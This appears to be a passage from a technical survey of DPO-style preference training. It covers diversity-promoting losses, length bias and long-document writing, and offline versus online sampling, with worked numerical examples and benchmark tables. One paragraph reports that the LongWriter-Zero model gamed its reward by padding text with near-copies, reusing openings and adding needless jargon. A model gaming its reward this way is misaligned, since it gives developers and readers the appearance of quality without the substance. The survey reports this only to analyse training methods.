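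$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{a}{\beta}$$

An exponent $\gamma$ above 1 makes common answers more common. Suppose the three dragon stories are equally good, and both $a$ and beta are 0.1. Readers then choose A over B 51.7% of the time and A over C 54.5% of the time, a bias that few developers would notice. But $\gamma$ is 2, so the shares of A, B and C move from 60, 30 and 10% to 78, 20 and 2%.

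Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but people still rated the more typical one as more helpful. The estimated $a$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality.

With a beta of 0.1, an $a$ of 0.57 would put $\gamma$ at 6.7, and the model would write story A almost every time. But the researchers measured log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Taken at face value, the estimate has to be divided by the answer's length, which gives a $\gamma$ of 1.29 for a 20-token joke and only 1.01 for a 500-token story. Even an exponent of 1.01 has some effect on long texts, whose total log-probabilities can differ by 50 or more, but the bias would explain much less of the sameness in stories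 than it would with an exponent of 6.7.

Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. Typical text may be clearer or better organised, in which case the labellers were right to prefer it.

### DivPO chooses different pairs

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), the method of Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss and changes which answers go into a pair:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt (100 in the story experiment).
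2. A reward model scores them.
3. Answers near the top score form one group, and answers near the bottom form another. A setting $\rho$ fixes how near, as a percentage of the range of scores.
4. The most unusual answer in the top group becomes the chosen one.
5. The most ordinary answer in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.

When $\rho$ is 0, DivPO is ordinary DPO on the best and worst answers. The most effective way to find unusual answers was to pick those with the lowest probability under the model. With this method, DivPO's labels favour text the model rarely writes, which is the opposite of a typicality bias.

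On the persona task, Lanchantin and colleagues report that DivPO made attributes 45.6% more diverse than online DPO did. That figure is in percentage points. Diversity rose from 8.5% with online DPO to 54.1% with DivPO, a more than sixfold increase.

Their other headline figure, a 74.6% increase in story diversity over DPO, comes from a task in which the model listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At the same setting, with $\rho$ at 30%, the quality score from ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model, fell by 6.4%.

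The original Llama then wrote a full one-paragraph story from each list of five words. The table gives results for sets of 16 stories.

| Model that chose the words | Distinct words | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

At 30%, the gain over DPO shrinks from 74.6% to 15%. No setting beats the original Llama on both distinct words and quality. No model trained with DivPO wrote a story in the experiment, and no person judged the results.

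### Diversity-weighted DPO gives unusual winners more influence

Chung and colleagues, most of whom work at the image-generation company Midjourney, keep ordinary pairs and change the weight of each one. Their loss, DDPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DDPO}} = \delta^w\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

where $\delta^w$ measures how far the chosen story is from the other stories written for the same prompt. Suppose four stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 from the rest. DDPO sets the smallest to zero and rescales the others so that the weights add up to four, which gives 0, 0.57, 1.14 and 2.29. The model learns nothing from a pair that the most typical story wins.

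These weights can reverse the preference of most readers. If many readers label the same pair, and 60% prefer a story with a weight of 0.57 to one with a weight of 2.29, the weighted labels favour the second story by 73% to 27%. In the actual data, each story appeared in roughly one pair, so the weight mainly determined how strongly the model learned from that story.

The training set had 421,330 stories from r/WritingPrompts, paired by votes. At least half of the 95,805 prompts had only two stories. Two stories are always equally far from each other, so both get a weight of 1, which makes DDPO the same as DPO for those prompts.

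The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then had each model write four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. The best Llama version, which used both semantic and style distance, came close to the human stories in diversity and to GPT-4o in quality score. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports a 23% gain in diversity and a 5% loss in quality score.

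Some of this variety may come from stories that ignore the prompt. For the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now," GPT-4o wrote four stories about nervous new leaders. DDPO wrote one about a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage, but also one about a couple sheltering from a storm and one about a child who meets spirits while diving. Stories like the last two raise a diversity score even if they ignore the prompt.

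Five of the paper's authors compared two sets of four stories at a time, without knowing which model wrote them. They read summaries because eight full stories would have been too much for one comparison. The remaining comparisons in each row were undecided.

| Question | DDPO vs. GPT-4o | DDPO vs. DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Which set has the highest-quality story? | 68% vs. 24% | 50% vs. 34% |
| Which set is more diverse? | 100% vs. 0% | 62% vs. 26% |

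The difference between DDPO and DPO was statistically significant for diversity but not for quality. However, the judges' agreement on diversity was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Summaries also leave out the prose itself.

The quality question favours varied sets because it concerns the best of four stories. Suppose one model's stories average 5.0 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 1.0. The best of four is about 5.5 from the first model and 5.8 from the second. The second model is the better choice for a writer who looks through several drafts, but someone who reads a single story would usually do better with the first.

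Chung and colleagues also compared DDPO with DivPO on smaller versions of their dataset. DDPO produced more diverse writing, but DivPO often had slightly higher quality scores. When prompts had at most four stories each, DDPO's quality fell, partly because so many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the quality but reduced diversity somewhat.

### Creative Preference Optimization adds novelty and surprise

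Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, argue that a creative answer should also be novel, surprising and good. Their method, CrPO, multiplies the DPO loss by a weighted sum of four scores for the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CrPO}} = (w_D D + w_N N + w_S S + w_Q Q)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

The scores measure diversity ($D$), novelty ($N$), surprise ($S$) and quality ($Q$, from a reward model), and the developer chooses the four weights. Setting $w_D$ to 1 and the other weights to 0 gives DDPO. Novelty measures how much an answer differs from other answers to the prompt in how closely related its words are. It uses the absolute difference, so an answer with an unusually narrow vocabulary can count as novel too.

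Ismayilzada and colleagues used data more varied than Reddit stories. They collected over 200,000 answers that people had given in more than 30 psychological tests of creativity, such as finding new uses for an object. At least two raters had scored each answer. They made 42,058 English pairs from these answers and trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on them.

A model trained for one trait, such as novelty, scored highest on that trait. This is good evidence that the loss works as designed, but training and testing used the same formulas. Adding the quality score made answers better but lowered the other scores. On NoveltyBench, an outside benchmark, CrPO models were more novel than the comparison models, but a model trained with plain supervised fine-tuning scored higher on quality.

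People who didn't know that a machine had written the text also made 320 comparisons of overall creativity on a sentence-completion task with four prompts. The CrPO version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four rivals, including GPT-4o and ordinary DPO. But with five CrPO versions and four rivals, each pairing had only about 16 comparisons, and completing a sentence is very different from writing a short story. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that CrPO models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic text, even when the prompt didn't ask for it.

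### Separating entropy from the pull to the reference

The KL penalty in DPO both rewards entropy and keeps the policy on text that the reference model finds likely. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, separate the two by multiplying the entropy part by a factor $c$. The best policy then has the same form as EntroPO's:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1/c}\, e^{r(x,y)/(c\beta)}$$

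In ordinary DPO, $c$ is 1, and EntroPO's settings for coding agents are equivalent to a $c$ of 1.1. If $c$ is 1.2 and the rewards are equal, the shares of the dragon stories change from 60, 30 and 10% to 56, 31 and 13%.

This formula also shows how to undo a typicality bias. The exponent on the reference probability becomes $\gamma/c$, so setting $c$ equal to $\gamma$ restores the original proportions among equally good stories. But this also makes real differences in quality count for less. If $\gamma$ is 2, a true reward lead of 0.1 multiplies a story's odds by 1.6 instead of 2.7.

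Omura and colleagues wanted sharper rather than more varied output. Their models, based on Mistral-7B, did better on mathematics and code with a $c$ slightly below 1. The share of distinct word pairs, a measure of diversity, rose from 63% with DPO to 69% at a $c$ of 1.2, and fell to 57% at 0.8. They did not test creative writing, so it is unknown whether readers would enjoy the more varied text.

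### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling needs no training. The user asks for, for example, five stories about a bear with a probability for each, and can request only stories with a probability below 10%. Zhang and colleagues reason that asking for one joke produces the most typical joke, while asking for a distribution of jokes produces a typical distribution, which is closer to what the model learned before preference training.

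The tests covered ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. On poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request, and human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%. It recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, so preference training had hidden much of the variety without removing it.

Asking for probabilities may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a plain request to list all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. Much of that gap came from where the instructions were placed, because the plain request covered only 76.3% when it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions given before the user's message).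 In Zhang and colleagues' creative tasks, asking for probabilities worked better than asking for a list, so the benefit may depend on the task.

### Does the extra diversity come free?

When several answers are equally good, a model can vary its answers without lowering their quality. If readers like all three dragon stories equally, a model that writes each a third of the time pleases them as much as one that writes story A 60% of the time. But a model often gives an answer a low probability because it is incoherent or off topic, so a method that favours rare answers depends on its quality judge to reject the bad ones.

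The table shows how researchers checked quality for each training method.

| Method | Source of the preference pairs | Automatic check | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivPO | the model's own answers | general reward model | none |
| DDPO | stories on Reddit | reward model trained on votes | five authors, summaries only |
| CrPO | people's answers to creativity tests | reward model trained on the same kind of data | 320 comparisons of sentence completions |
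| Entropy control | general chat data | mathematics, code and instruction tests | none |

None of these experiments had independent readers judge full stories. The evidence supports a large gain in measured diversity for a small loss in measured quality, but readers might notice a smaller or larger loss.

Researchers have also tried methods other than DPO. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses instruction tuning to teach a model to switch into freer passages that resemble a base model's writing. Annotators rated the resulting model's stories more creative than the ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3% of cases. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) optimises jointly for quality and differences in meaning, because earlier methods often rewarded only different wording. *Improving Diversity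 in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first trains the base model on more creative writing, so that reinforcement learning starts from a wider range.

### When many people use the same model

Making one model's output more varied only partly helps when many people use it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar. Another study found that people who wrote essays with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, produced less diverse content.

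If everyone gives the same prompt and takes the first answer, a more varied model reduces the overlap between their stories. Two users get the same dragon story 46% of the time from the reference model and 33% of the time from a model that writes all three stories equally often. When users give different prompts, the overlap comes more from shared habits, such as a favourite name or a way of ending scenes. DDPO's weights compare only stories for the same prompt, so they do little to reduce a habit that appears in all of them.

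The result also depends on how people choose. Suppose a model shows all three stories to each of 1,000 users. If everyone likes A best, they all choose A, however varied the stories are. If their tastes split 40, 35 and 25%, two random users choose the same story only about a third of the time. The DivPO, DDPO and CrPO experiments didn't test this, because they compared texts that a model wrote alone, not texts that people wrote with its help.

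## What changes when the output is thousands of words long?

When the output is thousands of words long, each preference pair stops training the model after a much smaller change in each word's probability, and people need far longer to label the pair. DPO still improved long documents in several experiments, but by less than good training examples or outside critiques did.

### How length enters the loss

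An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so small changes add up. Suppose training has raised the chosen answer's average log-ratio per token 0.005 above the rejected answer's, a change of about half a percent in each token's probability. The table gives the margin and the pair's weight in the next update (leaving out the factor of beta) when both answers have the same length and beta is 0.1.

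| Tokens in each answer | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.475 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.269 |
| 6,000 | 3 | 0.047 |

Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. At a gap of 0.005 per token, the short pair keeps nearly all of its weight, while the longest loses more than nine-tenths. The short pair would lose as much only if the gap were 0.15 per token, 30 times as large.

This is correct according to the derivation. Over 6,000 tokens, a gap of 0.005 per token makes the chosen text, relative to the rejected one, about ten trillion times as likely as it was before training. But a reader would hardly notice a half-percent change in the probability of each token. Dividing beta by 30 would restore the weight of the long pair, but it would also constrain any short answers in the same dataset much less.

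Unequal lengths cause a different problem. If training raises the log-ratio of every token by 0.01 in both answers, then with β = 0.1 a chosen answer of 3,000 tokens gains a margin of 2 over a rejected answer of 1,000 tokens, even though the model has learned nothing about quality.

### Why DPO makes answers longer

People and reward models tend to prefer longer answers even when the quality is the same, a bias that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists among the known faults of preference training. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO can strongly amplify this bias. The chosen answers in its training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens against 76 in Anthropic's dialogue data and 38 against 35 in the Reddit summaries. Yet DPO models trained on these pairs wrote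 answers about twice as long as those in the data.

The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers the trained models wrote. The dataset contained few answers as long as the models' own, so training on it could do little to correct their preference for long answers.

Their remedy, R-DPO, subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the original objective. Repeating DPO's derivation with this penalty changes the margin $m$ to

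$$m + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.27, and a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.73. The model therefore learns less from wins that length might explain.

At the same beta, the penalty shortened answers without significantly changing their win rate as judged by GPT-4. A larger beta also keeps answers short, but at equal lengths the penalised models had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. The growth in length may also explain why DPO's performance peaked early in the 2023 dialogue experiment. When Park and colleagues trained on the same data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data) and never improved on the win rate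 it had then. The penalised model kept improving for two epochs. Park and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's bias towards longer answers produced the early peak.

The penalty works less well in some later experiments. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that it reduced length only to a limited degree over repeated rounds of DPO. In *BA-DPO* (2026), which used human preferences on general requests, the penalty removed 77% to 89% of the length that DPO had added, but the model then favoured the shorter answer in pairs that differed in length. An automatic judge also gave an 8-billion-parameter model higher scores when its answers were longer, whichever correction it had received, so the scores could not be used to determine which correction was best.

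A fixed length penalty works poorly for long documents. If the chosen answer is 2,000 tokens longer, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 adds 20 to the margin and reduces the pair's weight to almost zero. The model would learn almost entirely from pairs in which the shorter text was preferred, even if the user had asked for 5,000 words.

### SimPO averages over tokens

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score an answer by its average log-probability per token and drop the reference model:

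$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the target margin by which the chosen answer's score has to exceed the rejected answer's. Without the division by length, the method produced longer and worse answers.

In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to a set of chat requests. After a statistical correction for length, a Mistral-7B model trained from the base version had a win rate of 15.1% with DPO, 17.4% with R-DPO and 21.5% with SimPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the corrected win rate was 40.3% with DPO and 44.7% with SimPO. The two methods' answers were almost the same length there, so the gain did not come from longer answers, but these were ordinary chat replies and not long documents.

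SimPO drops the KL penalty, so nothing in its loss keeps the policy near the starting model. It relies instead on a small learning rate and varied data to prevent drift. Meng and colleagues report that the divergence stayed low in practice.

A developer can keep the reference model and average the log-ratio instead, as DMPO does for trajectories. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, does this with a beta of 5. In the earlier example, every pair would have a margin of 0.025 and a weight of 0.494, whatever its length. But averaging effectively gives each answer a beta that depends on its length, 0.025 for 200 tokens and 0.0008 for 6,000. If the two answers differ in length, the $\log Z$ terms in DPO's derivation no longer cancel, because each is divided by its own answer's length.

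Averaging also changes what the model learns to write, because a complete report scores no higher than its first page if the quality is the same throughout. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) similarly argues that averaging undermines the total reward of an answer, and reports that adding averaging to a variant of DPO significantly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks.

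Averaging the log-ratios over tokens also gives local faults less weight. Suppose one sentence of 20 tokens contradicts the plot of a rejected 6,000-token story, and training lowers the log-ratio of each of those tokens by 1. This adds 2 to the margin under DPO's sum with a beta of 0.1, but only 0.017 under the average with a beta of 5.

Averaging doesn't remove every effect of length, either. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that models assign higher probabilities to tokens near the end of a long response, which raises the response's average log-probability. This should affect SimPO more than an averaged log-ratio, since the reference model probably has the same tendency.

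### LongWriter's examples of long text

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, asked eight language models for texts of up to 30,000 words and found that none managed much more than 2,000. The main cause was the length of the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. When the team capped those examples at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, the longest outputs of a 9-billion-parameter model were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. This limit matters for DPO because a model that never writes 10,000 words can't be used to generate preference pairs of that length.

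To get longer training examples, LongWriter had GPT-4o plan each document and write it one paragraph at a time, with all the earlier paragraphs in the prompt. Fine-tuning on 6,000 of these documents extended the models' output beyond 10,000 words. LongWriter then applied DPO to the fine-tuned model with 9 billion parameters.

The LongBench-Write benchmark has 120 prompts that specify a required length, and 27 of them ask for more than 4,000 words. An output of exactly the required length gets a length score of 100. If the user asks for 10,000 words, a model that writes 5,000 scores 50, and one that writes 20,000 scores 67. GPT-4o rates quality separately on six criteria, with instructions to ignore length.

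| 9-billion-parameter model | Length | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model (GLM-4-9B-Chat) | 51.0 | 85.5 |
| LongWriter, supervised fine-tuning | 78.6 | 82.3 |
| LongWriter, then DPO | 82.6 | 85.4 |

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in length. DPO added four points to the length score and three to the quality score, which brought quality back to the level of the ordinary chat model.

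### LongDPO compares one section at a time

Ping, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LongDPO*, started from two LongWriter models and trained them on pairs of sections instead of whole documents. They built the pairs in four steps:

1. The model writes four candidates for the next section, each up to 2,048 tokens long.
2. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rates each candidate from 1 to 5 on seven principles, including accuracy and reading experience.
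3. The highest-rated candidate that does not contradict facts recorded from earlier sections becomes the chosen one. Another, picked at random, becomes the rejected one.
4. If the chosen section's average rating is 2.5 or lower, the 70-billion-parameter model writes critiques and the original model rewrites the section.

Both candidates continue the same text, so the normalising terms cancel. The shorter pieces also keep more weight in training. For example, a pair of 2,048-token sections has a weight of 0.26 at a gap of 0.005 per token.

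For comparison, Ping and colleagues trained the same models with ordinary DPO on whole documents. The table gives length and quality scores on the English half of LongBench-Write, grouped by required word count. GPT-4o again judged quality.

| Model | Under 500 | 500–2,000 | 2,000–4,000 | Over 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Llama 8B | 88.1 / 86.0 | 74.5 / 86.9 | 89.1 / 88.3 | 80.8 / 79.2 |
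| with DPO | 90.9 / 85.8 | 76.7 / 85.5 | 90.0 / 90.5 | 81.1 / 80.9 |
| with LongDPO | 90.7 / 86.3 | 77.2 / 91.3 | 93.4 / 90.5 | 88.3 / 85.1 |
| LongWriter-Qwen 7B | 90.8 / 88.0 | 84.4 / 89.4 | 84.2 / 84.8 | 58.7 / 78.1 |
| with DPO | 86.3 / 88.2 | 88.7 / 89.2 | 89.3 / 84.1 | 60.9 / 78.8 |
| with LongDPO | 88.9 / 91.9 | 85.5 / 91.3 | 88.6 / 85.6 | 71.1 / 85.4 |

LongDPO's lead is clearest above 4,000 words, but that group is tiny. The detailed ratings are consistent with it containing 12 prompts. If so, LongDPO's four-point quality lead over plain DPO on the Llama model equals one extra point per document on one of six five-point ratings.

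The critiques seem to matter more for quality than the division into sections. Without them, the stepwise method's average quality was 86.3 for Llama and 85.1 for Qwen, compared with 85.7 and 85.1 for plain DPO. Adding the critiques raised it to 88.2 and 88.4. The critic was almost ten times the size of the models being trained, so part of LongDPO's gain comes from a stronger model's critiques.

Plain DPO did much better on *LongGenBench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether a model can follow instructions over a very long text. At 16,000 tokens, DPO raised the Llama model's completion of the assigned subtasks from 46% to 65%, and LongDPO raised it to 69%. At 32,000 tokens, completion was 35% for the original model, 65% with DPO and 67% with LongDPO. But even with LongDPO, the Llama model's overall score for carrying out the specific instructions was only about 20%.

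Three students also compared LongDPO's texts with texts the models wrote before preference training, and preferred LongDPO's in 62% to 65% of cases, depending on the criterion. The students did not compare LongDPO with plain DPO. They agreed with each other in 58% to 65% of cases. Ping and colleagues call this agreement high, but two people choosing at random, with the same shares of wins, ties and losses, would agree in 46% to 50% of cases.

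### Reinforcement learning needed a planning step

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO to write up to 14,000 tokens at a time. The reward had three parts:

- A length score was highest within a target range that another model had estimated for each request. A request for 3,000 words, for example, had a range of 2,700 to 3,300.
- A reward model trained on human preferences scored the writing.
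- A format score penalised repetition and missing sections.

Scoring length against a target range suits long documents better than R-DPO's length penalty, because a text can also lose points for being too short. A developer could use the same score to choose preference pairs for DPO.

The table compares versions of the model on two writing benchmarks. WritingBench uses a trained critic that scores from 1 to 10, and Arena-Write converts wins against six other models into an Elo rating.

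| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | WritingBench | Arena-Write |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on long examples | 8.08 | 964 |
| GRPO, writing the answer directly | 8.04 | 668 |
| GRPO, planning first | 8.12 | 1221 |
| More pretraining on books and articles, then supervised fine-tuning | – | 971 |
| More pretraining, then GRPO with planning | 8.69 | 1447 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning, but it did so only when the model planned before writing. Without a plan, it scored far lower on Arena-Write. Qwen2.5-72B judged Arena-Write and was also the base for their writing reward model, so the judge and the reward model may share biases. GPT-4.1 and three human annotators also favoured their model, LongWriter-Zero, over strong rivals, although the annotators called more comparisons ties.

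On LongBench-Write, LongWriter-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had a combined score for length and quality of 86.3. The 9-billion-parameter LongWriter with DPO scored 84.0. The difference is small given that LongWriter-Zero is more than three times as large and also had a planning step and more pretraining. No experiment here compares DPO with reinforcement learning by training the same model on long documents with each method.

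The trained model also developed habits that raised its reward without improving its writing. It reused openings such as "Early morning...", padded its text with slightly altered copies of earlier passages, and added sophisticated terms needlessly. Stronger checks for repetition reduced these habits but did not eliminate them.

Standard GRPO gives each token less influence on training when the answer is long, as *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains. Long failures therefore receive a weaker penalty per token than short ones, which can encourage long bad answers. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes a variant, DAPO, that gives every token the same weight, and proposes learning the weights instead.

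### Reading time, distant faults and good chapters in bad books

At 240 words a minute, a person needs a little over a minute to read two 200-token answers. Two 6,000-token answers, roughly 4,500 words each, take about 38 minutes. Labelling 10,000 pairs once would take around 200 hours for the short answers and 6,250 hours for the long ones, not counting time to reread passages or check facts.

In long texts, an error can also be far from the passage that shows it is an error. In one LongGenBench task, the model writes a year of weekly diary entries in which the narrator must visit a farmers' market every five weeks, starting in week 10. The original LongWriter-Llama included the visit in week 10 but omitted it in week 15. Each entry reads well alone, so a labeller has to remember the instruction and count the weeks to notice the omission. LongDPO's memory of earlier facts can help catch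 a later sentence that contradicts one of them, but when a visit is missing, there is no contradictory sentence to check.

A single label for a whole book is even less precise. If a reader prefers another novel to one with 18 good chapters and a failed ending, DPO makes the good chapters less likely along with the ending. As with whole conversations, more pairs would average out such errors, but novels take much longer to read than chat replies, so a developer can collect fewer pairs of them.

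Comparing texts section by section gives more preference labels for the same amount of reading. A person who reads two complete stories of four sections each reads eight sections and gives one preference. If they instead compare two versions of each section, continuing from the better one each time, they still read eight sections but give four preferences. However, they have to judge each section before knowing what follows. In a detective story, they may reject a version of the second section because a clue in it looks like padding, when the last section would have shown why the clue was there.

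## Does DPO need fresh samples from the model being trained?

DPO works without fresh samples, but usually works better with them. In the most direct comparison so far, DPO did about as well as GRPO when it used new answers continually sampled from the model being trained, and on mathematics it was enough to refresh the answers occasionally. The comparison covered single answers to mathematics problems and chat requests, so the question remains open for code, conversations and fiction.

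### The loss or the dataset?

When DPO does worse than reinforcement learning, as it did on programming contests, the cause could be the loss or the data. The loss can make even chosen answers less likely. The data are usually a fixed set of pairs, which resemble the model's own outputs less and less as training goes on. PPO and GRPO differ from ordinary DPO in both respects, so a simple comparison can't show which one is the cause.

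A better test is to keep the DPO loss and train on fresh samples from the model. If DPO then catches up, the dataset was the main problem. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) instead describes limitations of DPO-like losses themselves, and argues that offline methods beyond DPO are worth exploring.

### What a fixed dataset leaves out

The theoretical case against fixed data rests on coverage, which measures how well the answers in a dataset represent those that a policy might write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare the guarantees for DPO and for RLHF with online sampling. If the reference model wrote the answers in the pairs, each method falls short of the best policy by at most the order of

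$$\text{DPO: } C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{RLHF: } C_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers. $C_{\text{all}}$ is the largest ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ that any policy could reach. If the reference model gives some answer a probability of one in a million, $C_{\text{all}}$ is at least a million, because one possible policy gives that answer every time. $C_{\text{near}}$ is the largest ratio among policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. It is never larger than $C_{\text{all}}$ and can be much smaller, though Song and colleagues note that it can still be large.

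RLHF gets the better guarantee because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy currently writes, not only to the answers in the preference pairs. Suppose the reference model writes only answers A and B, and the best policy would write A 70% of the time and B 30%. DPO learns implicit rewards for A and B that are both 0.05 too low. Its loss depends only on the gap between them, which is correct, so the loss is as low as it would be for the best policy. But at a beta of 0.1, the probabilities of A and B are each multiplied by 0.61, and the remaining 39% goes to a third answer, C, that appears in no pair. This example, adapted from a proof by Song and colleagues, works even when people disagree about which answer is better, while the earlier example by Xu and colleagues needed a label that was certain.

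A real language model generalises from the answers in its data to similar ones, which can help or hurt. Suppose answer B lies halfway between A and C in the model's internal representation, and all three start with a probability of one third. The preference pairs compare only B and C, and B wins. Raising B's log-probability above C's also raises A's above B's by the same amount. With a gap of 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 67%, 24% and 9%.

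Both answers in the data have become less likely, as often happens with DPO in practice, and A is now the most common answer. That is the right result if A is the best answer, but the same training would also make A the most common if it were a bad answer that nobody had labelled.

Fresh samples can fix part of the problem without new labels. HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, trains on the fixed pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled answers from the policy. On the Reddit summarization task, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, and its divergence from the reference model was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. PPO still had a higher win rate in earlier work with a similar set-up.

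Song and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MT-Bench, where a judge scores the model's answer to a question and then its answer to a follow-up. DPO lowered the second-turn score from 7.89 to 7.41, while HyPO kept it at 7.75. The fresh samples therefore prevented most of the loss, even though the training data were general chat preferences not designed for follow-ups.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that any dataset fixed in advance is unlikely to cover enough for the strongest models. But new labels take money and time, and *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) points out that purely online methods waste the coverage of existing datasets, so it combines online methods with those datasets.

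### From offline to online DPO

A developer who labels a model's own answers automatically goes through five steps:

1. Copy the model's current weights into a generator.
2. Have the generator write several answers to each prompt.
3. Score the answers with a checker or a reward model.
4. Pair a better answer with a worse one.
5. Update the model with the DPO loss.

The versions of DPO differ in how often they return to the first step.

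| Version | When the generator gets new weights |
|---|---|
| Offline | only before training starts |
| Iterative | after each pass through the whole dataset |
| Semi-online | after a set number of updates, such as 10 or 100 |
| Online | after every update |

Offline pairs can also come from people or other models. Semi-online training saves time because the generator can answer all the prompts for the next 10 or 100 updates in parallel, without waiting for the model to change.

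### One model, trained offline and online

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with these versions of DPO and with GRPO. The math problems came from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition questions. A program checked each final answer against the known one, and each preference pair consisted of a random correct solution and a random incorrect one.

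For open-ended requests, they used 1,000 opening messages from WildChat. The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair. They trained separate models for the two tasks.

The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, then scores on two chat benchmarks with GPT-4o as the judge. (The paper's two tables label the chat columns differently, and the labels used here fit the error ranges in both.)

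| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

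Online DPO gained 11.3 points on MATH-500 and offline DPO gained only 6.3, even though the offline pairs came from the starting model, as DPO's standard recipe assumes. Switching from online DPO's loss to GRPO's made little difference, so most of offline DPO's shortfall on these tasks came from training on a fixed dataset.

On mathematics, refreshing the sampling model's weights every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update. On the chat task, training was too unstable with a refresh every 100 updates, and a refresh every 10 left the model 7 points behind online DPO on Arena-Hard. The chat task had only 1,000 prompts, so the model had seen all of them after 32 updates.

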